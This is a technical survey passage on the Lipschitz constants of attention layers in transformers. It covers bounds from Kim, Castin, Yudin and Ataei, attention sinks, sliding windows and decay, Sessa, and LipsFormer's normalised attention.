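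Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention with non-zero weight matrices has no global Lipschitz constant in any $p$-norm, including the Euclidean and maximum norms. Their proof sets one token to zero, which makes its attention weights uniform whatever the other tokens are. The derivative of its output then contains the variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. They also show that adding trained offsets to the queries and keys doesn't remove the problem.

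### Attention by squared distance

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement with a different score:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\|W_Qx_i - W_Kx_j\|^2}{\sqrt d}.$$

A key far from the query now gets a low score, whatever its direction. In the three-token example with unit projections, the first token's score is 0 with itself and $-s^2$ with each of the other two. For $s = 10$, those two have weights of about $e^{-100}$, so their large values contribute almost nothing to the output. The derivative of the first output with respect to its own token is at most about 1.65, reached near $s = 1.35$.

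This works only if queries and keys use the same matrix. Otherwise a token's query can be far from its own key, and distant tokens can get as much weight as the token itself. Suppose the query map multiplies by 1 and the key map by 2, and take the tokens $t$ and 0. The first token's query is $t$, its key is $2t$ and the other key is 0, so both keys are at distance $t$ and each gets half the weight. Moving the second token changes the first output at a rate of $\tfrac12 - t^2$, which is about $-10{,}000$ for $t = 100$.

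With tied matrices, a token's score with itself is always the highest possible. A token at distance $r$ has at most $e^{-r^2}$ times the weight of the token itself (again with unit projections), so it adds at most $r^2e^{-r^2} \le 0.37$ to the variance. But $n$ tokens at distance $\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about 2.6 for a thousand tokens, together have as much weight as the token itself, and the variance can then be of order $\log n$.

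The bound that Kim and colleagues prove has this growth. When the size of a change is its largest coordinate, the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of several weight norms and the factor

$$4x + \frac{1}{\sqrt d}, \qquad\text{where } x\,e^{x+1} = n-1.$$

For $d = 1$ the factor is 11.5 at 100 tokens, 18.7 at 1,000 and 42.9 at a million. In Euclidean distance over the whole sequence, the bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt n$. A variant of the proof covers causal masks. Kim and colleagues searched for the steepest input to a layer with one head and one coordinate, at lengths from 100 to 1,000. The slopes they found grew with length at nearly the same logarithmic rate as the bound, though the bound's constant factor may still be loose.

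They also tested the change in small transformers that predict English text one character at a time. Squared distance alone hardly reduced accuracy, and tying the matrices reduced it a little. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which makes the layer a contraction, reduced it noticeably more at equal depth. With a fixed learning rate, dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while the tied and divided versions trained stably up to 18. The best test losses were 1.017 for dot products with 8 layers, 1.008 for the tied version with 12 and 1.029 for the divided version with 16. Extra depth recovered most of the performance lost to the constraint, but these are very small models, and work on training Lipschitz transformers at scale came later.

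### Tokens in a ball

Dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. Kim and colleagues considered restricting the inputs in this way, but warned that the constant could be very large and would depend on the range of the tokens, which differs from layer to layer. Normalisation bounds this range. As in the Mamba block, it confines the tokens to a set fixed by its trained gains and offsets, so their norm never exceeds some $R$. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) analyses attention on such tokens.

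Let $\bar s = \|W\|R^2$, the largest possible score between two tokens of norm at most $R$, and suppose no token changes by more than $\delta$. Each of the three terms of the derivative then has a simple bound.

- The content term is an average of changes, so it is at most $\delta$.
- The covariance of points in a ball of radius $R$ has norm at most $R^2$, so the query term is at most $\bar s\,\delta$.
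- The average distance of the tokens from their mean is at most $R$, so the key term is also at most $\bar s\,\delta$.

Adding them gives

$$|dy_i| \le \|W_V\|\,(1+2\bar s)\,\delta$$

for every output and every sequence length. The ball is convex, so the straight line between two admissible inputs stays inside it, and the same constant bounds large changes as well as small ones. This is a data-free certificate in the worst-step norm, and it needs neither a floor nor any decay.

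The certificate is also nearly tight. Castin and colleagues put half of the tokens at each end of a diameter and one more at zero. With one coordinate and unit weights, the slope at the zero token approaches $1+\bar s$ as the sequence grows, so the bound is too large by a factor of at most 2.

The constant can still be large. Castin and colleagues estimated a quantity no larger than $\bar s$ in the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2 and found values on the order of 100 to 1,000, so the certified slope of one head is at least about 200 to 2,000 times the norm of its value matrix. The bound for several heads is the sum of the single-head bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix. The certificate applies to changes in the normalised tokens, and normalisation can make a change in the raw tokens much larger.

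### How length enters the energy norm

Castin and colleagues analyze the energy norm, in which sequence length matters. If a thousand tokens all attend to the same earlier token, changing that token by 1 changes a thousand outputs by about 1 each. The worst-step ratio is 1 and the energy ratio is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$.

Bounding the three terms in this norm and adding them gives at most

$$\|W_V\|\big((1+\bar s)\sqrt n + \bar s\big).$$

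Castin and colleagues combine the same three estimates a little less tightly and state, for masked attention,

$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\bar s^2(n+1)+n}.$$

They prove with a simple construction that the growth like $\sqrt n$ is unavoidable at realistic lengths. In one dimension with unit weights, let one token equal $R$ and all the others $R/2$. Each small token gives the large token the score $R^2/2$ and every small token the score $R^2/4$. For $R = 8$ the scores are 32 and 16, so even 999 small tokens together hold only about 0.01 per cent of the weight. Every output follows the large token, and the energy ratio is about $\sqrt{999}$.

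The construction stops working when the small tokens become so numerous that they outweigh the large one, which takes a length exponential in $R^2$. Beyond that point a second bound takes over. It treats the sequence as a distribution of tokens, so the length drops out, and for unmasked attention it reads

$$\|W_V\|\,(1+3\bar s)\,e^{2\bar s}.$$

The bound contains an exponential because scores lie between $-\bar s$ and $\bar s$, so no attention weight can exceed $e^{2\bar s}/n$. Castin and colleagues credit this mean-field bound to earlier work. They show that exponential growth in $R^2$ does occur, although the exponent in their worst case can be as small as one sixteenth of the bound's.

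For $\bar s = 4$ and a value matrix of norm 1, the bounds compare as follows.

| Bound | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-step norm | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Energy norm, growing with length | 162 | 1,585 | none |
| Energy norm, mean-field | 38,750 | 38,750 | 38,750 |

Here the mean-field energy bound is smaller than the $\sqrt n$ energy bound only beyond about 60 million tokens. At $\bar s = 100$, the mean-field bound's exponential factor alone is about $10^{87}$, so the $\sqrt n$ bound is the relevant one for any text a trained model will process.

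Castin and colleagues state the same mean-field bound for masked attention, but it can't hold in that form. If all scores are zero and the value matrix is the identity, each output is the average of the tokens so far and the bound equals 1. Changing the first of two tokens by 1 then changes the outputs by 1 and $\tfrac12$, so the Euclidean norm of the output change is $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$ times that of the input change. Hardy's inequality, a classical result on running averages, shows that the bound holds if it is doubled.

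If the length is fixed and all tokens grow in proportion, each token eventually attends to a single token, and the covariance under its attention weights vanishes exponentially fast. The local Lipschitz constant is then at most about $\|W_V\|\sqrt n$, whatever the radius. Inputs with exact ties, such as the zero token above, are exceptions. They have probability zero under any continuous distribution, but a bound over the whole ball must still cover them and nearby inputs.

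Real text falls between these extremes. Castin and colleagues computed the local Lipschitz constant of attention layers in BERT on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, and in a randomly initialised GPT-2 on news text. It grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on these texts and like $\sqrt n$ on inputs built like the construction above. In the pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, because the magnitude of the tokens entering the attention layers also changed with passage length. This doesn't contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed radius.

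### A bound that depends on the attention weights

All of these constants cover every input in a ball. At one particular input, the attention weights are known, and a bound can use them. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, start from the derivative of the softmax at weights $w$, which is the matrix

$$D(w) = \mathrm{diag}(w) - ww^\top.$$

They prove that its norm is at most

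$$w_{(1)}\big(1-w_{(1)}+w_{(2)}\big),$$

where $w_{(1)}$ and $w_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights. This never exceeds $1/2$, which it reaches when two tokens share all the attention equally. For the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it gives 0.135, the exact norm, where an earlier estimate, $2w_{(1)}(1-w_{(1)})$, gives 0.18. On the attention weights of a large image classifier, the new estimate was off by 3.5 per cent on average and the earlier one by 85 per cent.

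For the whole layer at input $X$, the matrix with the tokens as rows, Yudin and colleagues obtain the local bound

$$\|W_V\|\Big(\|P\| + 2\|X\|^2\,\|W\|\,\max_i\|D(w_i)\|\Big),$$

where $P$ is the matrix of attention weights and $w_i$ its $i$-th row. In the three-token example with $s = 10$, the first row has the weights $1/3, 1/3, 1/3$ and the bound is about 134. The true value is about 67.

If every token puts 99 per cent of its attention on one other token and the rest on a second, $\|D(w_i)\|$ is at most 0.02 instead of $1/2$, and that part of the bound falls by a factor of 25. If every token spreads its attention evenly, $\|D(w_i)\|$ is only $1/n$, but $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$, so the two factors of $n$ cancel. Attention has its steepest slope at the zero token, which attends to all tokens equally. Concentrated attention therefore makes a layer less sensitive, while even attention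 helps only if the tokens are close together.

The factor $\|X\|^2$ also means that the bound can grow in proportion to the sequence length, faster than the $\sqrt n$ growth of Castin and colleagues' bound. On the same classifier, with 5,000 images of 196 tokens each, the weights more than offset this growth, and Yudin and colleagues found that their bound was well below the earlier ones on average over all heads and layers.

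They then added a penalty on the softmax estimate to the training loss. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, the strongest version raised accuracy from 13.11 to 18.90 per cent against an attack that could change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.05 to 88.83 per cent. A milder version kept the ordinary accuracy and reached 15.47 per cent under the same attack. These gains were measured against particular attacks, and a different attack could do better. Like the local bound for the order-book models, the estimate holds only near the inputs used to calculate it.

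### Computing the worst case for one head

A third kind of bound falls between a bound for every input and a bound at one input. It limits how far the output can move when each token in a given text varies within a small set around its actual value. Ataei studies this problem for one attention head with fixed weights. The quantity to bound is a single number computed linearly from the head's output, such as its contribution to the model's preference for one next word over another.

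Some versions of the worst-case problem can be solved exactly and quickly. If the values are fixed and each score can lie anywhere in its own interval, the worst case sets the scores of the keys with the highest values to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. Sorting the values leaves only $n+1$ combinations to compare.

A fixed query is also easy, even if the keys and values vary together. The output is a ratio,

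$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

where $h_j$ is the value of token $j$ in the chosen direction. It can reach a level $\lambda$ exactly when $\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\lambda)$ can reach zero. With the query fixed, each term of this sum depends on one token only, so we can maximise the terms separately and then search for the largest possible $\lambda$.

A small case shows the method. Let one key have score 0 and value 0, and let the other have score $u$ and value $2-u$, with $u$ between $-1$ and 1. For a given $\lambda$ the sum is

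$$-\lambda + e^u(2-u-\lambda),$$

which is largest at $u = 1-\lambda$, where it equals $-\lambda + e^{1-\lambda}$. This is zero at $\lambda = 1$, so the worst case is 1, at $u = 0$. A bound that takes the highest score and the highest value separately gives $3e/(1+e) \approx 2.19$, because it pairs a value of 3 with a score that only goes with a value of 1.

The worst case can become hard to compute when the query and a key vary together. Ataei considers two tokens $u$ and $u'$ with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, a score $u^\top Qu'$ between them, and fixed values. The output rises with the score, so the worst case is the largest score. Since the score is linear in each coordinate separately, it reaches its maximum at a point where every coordinate is 1 or $-1$. For a suitable $Q$, finding the best signs amounts to solving maximum cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a network into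 two groups with as many links as possible between them. Maximum cut is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard even with two tokens because the difficulty grows with the number of coordinates.

| What varies | Worst case for one head |
|---|---|
| Scores within intervals, values fixed | Exact, by sorting |
| Keys and values in boxes or ellipsoids, query fixed | Exact and fast |
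| Every token, each from a list of candidates | Exact and fast |
| Query and key together, in boxes | NP-hard with two tokens |
| The same, with a score range between 1.12 and 2 | NP-hard even to within 1/200 of the output's range |

The problem is hard in the rows where the product of a varying query and a varying key determines the scores. The softmax isn't the cause, since it is the same in every row. A list of possible synonyms for each word also allows a vast number of combinations, but that case can be handled by running the method for fixed queries once for every candidate query. The hardness proofs rely on the corners of boxes. If the two tokens vary in balls centred at zero instead, the problem with fixed values is easy again. Ataei leaves open the case of balls with more keys or varying values.

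### Relaxations and their cost

When the exact answer is infeasible to compute, a relaxation can give a valid upper bound. Ataei compares two. The one that takes less computation limits the attention weights to the intervals that the scores allow and gives each token its most favourable value. Its error shrinks only linearly with the perturbation size, because it has the same flaw as the separate bound in the small case above. If $u$ can vary only between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, that bound gives 1.10, but the true worst case is still 1.

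The second relaxation tracks how weights and values change together. It introduces a matrix of unknowns for the products of weights and token changes, and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, as the matrix of true products would be. It bounds the exponential in the softmax exactly from below and by a chord from above. If the logarithm of a weight can vary by $w$, the chord overshoots by at most $w^2/8$ times the largest value of that weight. Halving the perturbation therefore cuts this error to about a quarter. Ataei proves that the error of the whole relaxation is also quadratic in the perturbation, and that this is the best possible order for this relaxation.

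Ataei tested both bounds on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts. Every normalised token, including the query, could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed fraction of the token's norm. The table gives each bound's median error as a share of the distance the output can actually move.

| Radius, share of token length | Cheaper bound | Coupled relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
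| 0.2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 32.2% | 13.5% |
| 2% | 34.9% | 21.2% |

The two largest radii also include later positions in the text. On every head, the relaxation gave tighter bounds than linear bound propagation, the standard fast method for verifying neural networks, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Linear bound propagation bounds each operation separately with linear functions, so it adds up worst cases that can't occur together. Most of the looseness in the interval certificate for the Mamba block had the same cause.

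Both relaxations are highly accurate only for very small perturbations, because GPT-2's attention is so sensitive. Perturbing each token by about 0.4 per cent of its length is enough for the certified range of some attention weight to span a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. For larger perturbations, several keys compete and both relaxations become loose. Splitting the set of inputs and bounding each part separately reduced the median error on one prompt from 8.7 to 2.0 per cent, at a radius of 1 per cent with 24 solves per head.

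The relaxation is slow. On four processor threads, one head took a median of 22 seconds with 5 keys, 115 seconds with 9 keys and 382 seconds with 13 keys. At the 13-key rate, covering all 144 heads for one position and one output direction would take about 15 hours. The matrix of unknowns has about 2,500 rows at 13 keys and would have about 193,000 at 1,000 keys. The exact method for a fixed query took 0.13 seconds per head, and the faster bound handles a million keys in 1.4 seconds once the score intervals are known.

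Numerical solvers stop at an approximate solution, so the optimum they report can be too low to be a valid upper bound. In a preliminary run on small artificial heads, 230 of about 60,000 cases had an input that reached a value above the reported optimum. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to compute a slightly larger bound. This bound is valid however inaccurate the solver was, and it includes an allowance for rounding.

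## Whether attention forgets over time

A layer with a transition below 1 forgets because every step shrinks the remaining influence of past inputs. Attention has no such step, so an old token's influence fades only if later queries give it less and less weight.

### The cache as a state

Attention can still be written in the same recurrent form as the other layers. *B'MOJO* (Zancato, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes the cache as a row of $N$ slots, each holding one token's key and value. At each step the transition moves every entry along one slot, which discards the oldest and frees a slot for the new token. The softmax appears only in the readout. With full attention the row is as long as the text, so no entry is discarded.

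A full cache therefore can't contract. If two runs of one layer start from caches that hold different texts and then read the same tokens, the old entries still differ by as much as they did at the start, however many tokens the runs read. The outputs may converge anyway. If the old entries receive total attention weight $\pi_t$ in one run and $\pi'_t$ in the other, and every value vector has norm at most $V$, the outputs differ by at most $2V(\pi_t+\pi'_t)$.

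That weight can take a long time to fade. If all the scores of a query lie within $\Delta$ of one another, then $m$ old entries hold at most

$$\frac{m\,e^{\Delta}}{m\,e^{\Delta}+n}$$

of the weight after $n$ new tokens. For 100 old entries and $\Delta = 2$, this limit falls below 1 per cent only after about 73,000 new tokens. A recurrence with transition 0.9 shrinks a gap to 1 per cent in 44 steps.

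Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, find the same slow rate by treating softmax attention as a running average. For long contexts, step $t$ multiplies the old memory by $(t-1)/t$ and the new entry by $1/t$. The factor $(t-1)/t$ approaches 1, so no constant below 1 bounds it at every step. An entry written at step $s$ keeps a fraction $s/T$ of its original weight at step $T$. They infer that the memory gradually stops changing and that a model would learn less and less from a very long context. However, the average is in a space with infinitely many coordinates, where a query that closely matches one key can still pick out that entry. They also name features of real models, such as multiple heads, that could prevent the effect.

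For attention, a property of the output is more useful than contraction of the state. *State-space fading memory* (2026) defines such a property, in which a decaying function of age limits the effect of past input differences on the current output. Attention with even weights doesn't have it, because the combined weight of old tokens stays large even as the weight of each one shrinks. After 10,000 tokens, each token has a weight of 0.0001, so the most recent 100 together have 1 per cent of the weight. If all the earlier values change by $d$, the output changes by $0.99d$.

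### The energy of one early change

Now change the value of the first token by $d$ and leave its key alone. Many changes to a token do this, because the keys of a head usually have fewer coordinates than the tokens. If step $t$ gives the first token the weight $w_t$, the output at that step changes by $w_t d$, and the energy of the change after $T$ steps is

$$d^2\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t^2.$$

If the weight never falls below $p$, this sum is at least $p^2d^2T$, so the energy ratio is at least $p\sqrt T$. The energy ratio also grew as $\sqrt T$ for the selective cell that wrote once and then held its state.

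| Weight on the first token at step $t$ | Energy ratio, 10,000 steps | Energy ratio, 1 million steps | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | $0.1d$ |
| $1/\sqrt t$ | 3.1 | 3.8 | $d$ |
| $1/t$ | 1.28 | 1.28 | $d$ |

The sum of squared weights converges if the weights fall faster than $1/\sqrt t$. With equal weights of $1/t$, it approaches $\pi^2/6$. The pattern of weights doesn't matter in the worst-step norm, because no weight exceeds 1 and so no output moves by more than $d$.

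The growth must eventually stop if tokens have bounded size. If all scores lie between $-\bar s$ and $\bar s$, one token's weight is at most $e^{2\bar s}/(e^{2\bar s}+t-1)$, and the energy ratio can't exceed about $e^{\bar s}$. This bound agrees with the mean-field bound in the previous section. It is about 55 for $\bar s = 4$ and about $10^{43}$ for $\bar s = 100$, the low end of what Castin and colleagues estimated in BERT and GPT-2.

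A token's attention weight can easily stay high at any sequence length a real model will process. Among 10,000 other tokens that all have the same score, a token needs a score only 7 higher than theirs to receive 10 per cent of the attention. Among a million, it needs a score 11.6 higher.

### Where trained models put their attention

In large language models, the first token holds a high attention weight. This token is usually a start-of-sequence marker, which carries no content. A token that draws attention without contributing much is called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the start marker. About 80 per cent of that model's heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey,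 reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 per cent of heads.

An average weight is enough for the energy argument, because the mean of the squares is at least the square of the mean. A head whose average weight on the first token is 0.3 has an energy ratio of at least $0.3\sqrt T$ for changes to that token's value. If the average is still 0.3 at 10,000 tokens, the ratio is at least 30.

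This matters less for the marker itself, because the marker is the same in every prompt and changing the input doesn't affect it. A rounding error in its cached value would still affect every later step. The marker's value also tends to be small. In one Gemma 7B head that Barbero and colleagues examined, it had the smallest norm of any token's value. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the values of sink tokens vary much less than those of other tokens, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value as approximately zero in its analysis.

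Putting more weight on the marker thus reduces a head's influence. If the marker gets 80 per cent of the weight and the other tokens share the rest evenly, an ordinary token has a weight of about $0.2/t$, and the energy ratio for a change to its value is at most about 0.26. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reading. In deeper layers, removing a head with a high average weight on the first token tended to affect scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, less than removing other heads.

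Barbero and colleagues also tested the damping effect directly by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and following the change through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the marker. This fits the idea that sinks limit sensitivity, but removing a token that many heads rely on may disturb the model in other ways.

There is less evidence on tokens with content. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked one head of LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt (the instructions at the start) dropped sharply from one turn to the next and stayed roughly level within a turn. Results from one head of an older model with a context of 4,096 tokens can't show whether attention weights on such tokens generally fall faster than $1/\sqrt t$.

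### A sliding window

The simplest way to guarantee forgetting is to keep only the last $N$ tokens. Two caches that then read the same tokens are identical after $N$ steps. There is even a common quadratic Lyapunov function. Let $e_j$ be the gap in the entry of age $j$, choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and define

$$V = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\alpha^{2j}|e_j|^2.$$

Each step makes every entry one step older and adds no new gap, so $V$ falls by at least the factor $\alpha^2$.

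The window also fixes the energy gain. In the bound for tokens in a ball, the factor $\sqrt n$ arose because one token can influence all $n$ outputs. With a window it influences at most $N$, so the gain is at most

$$\|W_V\|\big((1+\bar s)\sqrt N+\bar s\big)$$

at every length. With $\bar s = 4$, a value matrix of norm 1 and a window of 1,000 tokens, this is 162.

A layer with windowed attention loses everything older than the window. Pretrained models also tend to break down when the window drops the first token, because many of their heads rely on it. *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual fix, which is to keep the first few entries permanently alongside the recent ones. The model then runs stably on an endless stream with constant memory. But it computed the kept entries before any later text arrived, so they can't carry information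 about text the window has dropped.

The repair brings back the $\sqrt T$ growth, now with no upper bound. A kept entry shares the attention weight with only $N$ others, so its weight can stay at 0.1 forever even when the tokens are bounded. A certificate can avoid this by treating the kept entries as constants, but that is valid only if they are the same in every input, as a start marker is. If they hold the first words of a user's text, the effect of changing those words never fades.

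*State Space Attention* (Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) uses a small network to choose what to keep in memory. When the memory is full, the network scores the stored blocks of tokens together with the newest candidate, and the model discards the lowest-scoring block. In one test, the model had to reproduce a marked passage from a sequence of 3,072 tokens with room for only 128 in memory. It succeeded in 98.70 per cent of cases. Full attention succeeded in 100 per cent, and the same model succeeded in 0.00 per cent when it always dropped the oldest tokens. Several recurrent models also reached 100 per cent, because the text after the passage was noise that they could ignore.

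Learned retention bounds the size of the state but doesn't guarantee forgetting, because the model may keep a block for as long as its score stays high. It also makes the layer discontinuous, because when two blocks have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the token vectors can change which one the model keeps. No Lipschitz constant holds near such ties.

### Weights that fade with distance

A gentler method multiplies each token's unnormalised weight by $g^{\ell}$, where $g < 1$ and $\ell$ is the token's age. The softmax total always includes the current token, whose score is at least $-\bar s$. A token of age $\ell$ therefore has a weight of at most $e^{2\bar s}g^\ell$. Adding up these limits, with each capped at 1, gives an effective window of about

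$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2\bar s}{\ln(1/g)}+\frac{1}{1-g}.$$

The sliding-window bound holds with $N_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $N$. For $g = 0.99$ and $\bar s = 4$, the effective window is about 900 tokens and the gain is at most 154. For $\bar s = 100$, the effective window is about 20,000 tokens, whereas the limit without decay grew exponentially with $\bar s$.

The decay also limits retrieval. At $g = 0.99$, a token 2,000 steps back needs a score about 20 higher than the current token's to get the same weight. If the scores lie between $-4$ and 4, the older token's weight can't exceed 0.00001.

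Zhong and colleagues discuss a more flexible version, in which each token computes its own decay factors through a sigmoid. They cite earlier work in which such gates improved softmax attention. A sigmoid can come arbitrarily close to 1, so the guarantee again requires a cap below 1 that holds for every admissible token. Changing a token also changes the decay of everything before it, which adds a term to the sensitivity bound.

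### A compressed state, and attention inside a recurrence

Replacing the cache with a fixed-size matrix gives exponential forgetting if the decay factors are capped below 1, as in gated linear attention. Recall is no longer exact, however, because new entries interfere with old ones. Zhong and colleagues calculate how fast this interference grows for random keys and values. In a plain linear memory with 64-coordinate keys, it is as strong as the stored value after about 64 entries. By their formula for softmax attention without the normalising sum, this takes about 1.2 million entries, but softmax attention has to keep the whole cache.

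Zancato and colleagues combine the two kinds of memory. Attention in their model runs over a recurrent state, the most recent tokens, and older tokens that the recurrent state predicted badly. The recurrent part can have its own certificate, but the stored tokens don't fade, so the $\sqrt T$ growth applies to them as long as the model keeps them.

*Sessa* instead puts attention inside the recurrence. An ordinary attention step first produces $f_t$, and the layer then adds a weighted average of its own past outputs:

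$$s_t = f_t+\gamma_t\sum_{j<t}\alpha_{tj}\,s_j, \qquad |\gamma_t|<1.$$

The weights $\alpha_{tj}$ come from a second softmax and add up to 1. If $|\gamma_t|$ never exceeds $\rho<1$ and no $f_t$ is larger than $F$, then no output exceeds $F/(1-\rho)$. This follows by induction, since $F+\rho F/(1-\rho) = F/(1-\rho)$. With the weights held fixed, the worst-step gain from $f$ to $s$ is at most $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 5 for $\rho = 0.8$.

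The paper also proves a bound on how slowly the influence of one change fades. If every feedback weight at step $t$ is at most $c/t$, and $|\gamma_t|$ is at most $\gamma$ with $\gamma c<1$, then the effect of a change in one $f$ after $\ell$ steps is at most a constant times $\ell^{-(1-\gamma c)}$. For exactly even weights, where $c = 1$, the paper gives a closed formula, which the table uses to show how much of a change of size 1 at the first step remains.

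| Layer | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence with transition 0.99 | 0.37 | $2\times10^{-44}$ |
| Attention with even weights | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Sessa, even weights, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.056 | 0.0056 |
| Sessa, even weights, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.34 | 0.14 |

The influence fades more slowly than in attention because a past output passes its content on to later outputs, which pass it on again. This helps memory, but the energy gain may no longer be finite. For even weights, the energy sum converges only if $\gamma<1/2$. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the energy ratio is about 18 after 10,000 steps and 70 after a million, and it keeps growing.

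The decay theorem also covers only a narrow case. If the feedback scores at each step lie within $\Delta$ of one another, $c$ can be as large as $e^\Delta$, so $\gamma c<1$ is guaranteed only when $\Delta<\ln(1/\gamma)$. This limit is 0.69 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.22 for $\gamma = 0.8$. If $\gamma_t$ is constant and the feedback always attends to the first output, the effect of a change in that output never falls below $\gamma$. The comparison with other architectures is similarly restricted because it assumes that attention can't concentrate on a few tokens and that Mamba can't keep its timescales near zero for long. Both layers can hold a token much longer when they do.

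When the weights also depend on the changed token, the theorem still holds up to a logarithmic factor under further smoothness assumptions. Stacking layers weakens the guarantee. If all $L$ layers have the same exponent $\beta = 1-\gamma c$, the paper guarantees decay only when $L(1-\beta)<1$, which already excludes two layers with $\beta = 0.5$. The paper also constructs deep Sessa networks, without normalisation and with weights chosen for each length, in which the influence of a selected token stays constant or grows with distance. It presents this as an advantage for retrieval, but these networks rule out a forgetting certificate for the whole architecture.

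## Stacking layers, and transformers built to be Lipschitz

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which are small networks that process each token separately. Each layer has a skip connection around it, and a certificate for the whole model has to combine the Lipschitz constants of all these parts.

### Branches and skip connections

If the layer inside a skip connection, called a branch, computes $f$ with constant $L$, the composition rules give the connection $x+f(x)$ a constant of at most $1+L$. This gave the bound of $2^{24}$ for 24 branches with $L=1$. Real attention layers have much larger certified constants. The estimates for BERT and GPT-2 gave a slope of at least about 200 for one head with a value matrix of norm 1. Twelve such layers give a bound of more than $10^{27}$, before counting the feed-forward layers.

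Weighting the branch slows the growth. With $x+\alpha f(x)$, each connection contributes a factor of $1+\alpha L$. With the weighted average $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha f(x)$, the factor is $1-\alpha+\alpha L$. If $L=1$, this factor is 1, so the bound stays at 1 at any depth. The table gives the certified constant after 24 connections.

| Branch constant $L$ | Plain sum | Branch scaled by 0.1 | Weighted average, $\alpha=1/24$ |
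|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.7\times10^7$ | 9.8 | 1 |
| 2 | $2.8\times10^{11}$ | 79 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $9.8\times10^{24}$ | $1.7\times10^7$ | 2,090 |
| 100 | $1.3\times10^{48}$ | $9.8\times10^{24}$ | $1.1\times10^{17}$ |

Even the weighted average needs branch constants close to 1 if the bound is to stay small.

The true constant can be far lower than these products. A residual connection reaches $1+L$ only if the branch's output changes in the same direction as its input. For example, the branch $f(x)=-x/2$ has constant $1/2$, so the rule gives 1.5 for the connection, but $x+f(x)=x/2$ has constant $1/2$. Multiplying across layers can loosen the bound further. Suppose layer $i$ of 24 doubles coordinate $i$ and leaves the others alone. Every layer has constant 2, so the product is $2^{24}$, but the stack has constant 2 because each coordinate is doubled at most once. Computing the exact constant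 of a network is NP-hard, so researchers mostly accept the product or redesign the layers to make it smaller.

### LipsFormer

To stabilize training, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) redesigned an image transformer in *LipsFormer* so that every part has a finite Lipschitz constant. They claim that a skip connection is always expansive, but with the branch $-x/2$ the output is $x/2$, which is a contraction. Scaling each branch by 0.1 or 0.2 at the start of training, as they propose, still reduces the Lipschitz bound.

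Qi and colleagues replace layer normalisation because dividing by the standard deviation has an unlimited slope near a token whose coordinates are all equal. Their CenterNorm only subtracts the mean and multiplies by $D/(D-1)$, where $D$ is the width. This factor is also its Lipschitz constant, which is 1.016 at width 64. Unlike layer normalisation, CenterNorm doesn't limit the size of the tokens, and ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant on tokens of unlimited size, so they also normalise inside the attention layer. They divide each query, key and value vector $u$ by $\sqrt{|u|^2+\epsilon}$, and use the product of normalised queries and keys, times a constant $\tau$, as the score. A factor $\nu$ scales the output.

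For a sequence of $N$ tokens, their bound on this layer in the energy norm is

$$\frac{2\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(N(N-1)\,\tau\|W_K\|+(N-1)\,\tau\|W_Q\|+N\|W_V\|\Big).$$

With $N=128$, $\tau=12$, $\nu=1$, $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ and weight norms of 1, this is about 390 million. The growth with $N^2$ is avoidable. Dividing by $\sqrt{|u|^2+\epsilon}$ has slope at most $1/\sqrt\epsilon$, so if no token changes by more than $\delta$, no score changes by more than $\tau(\|W_Q\|+\|W_K\|)\delta/\sqrt\epsilon$. By the softmax estimate of the attention section, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most the same amount. The values have length at most 1, so the worst-step constant is at most

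$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt\epsilon}\Big(\|W_V\|+\tau\|W_Q\|+\tau\|W_K\|\Big),$$

or 25,000 for the same numbers at every length. Converting to the energy norm multiplies this by at most $\sqrt{128}$, which gives 283,000. Both bounds depend heavily on $\epsilon$, and neither exists for $\epsilon=0$, because a tiny change can then reverse the direction of a very short vector.

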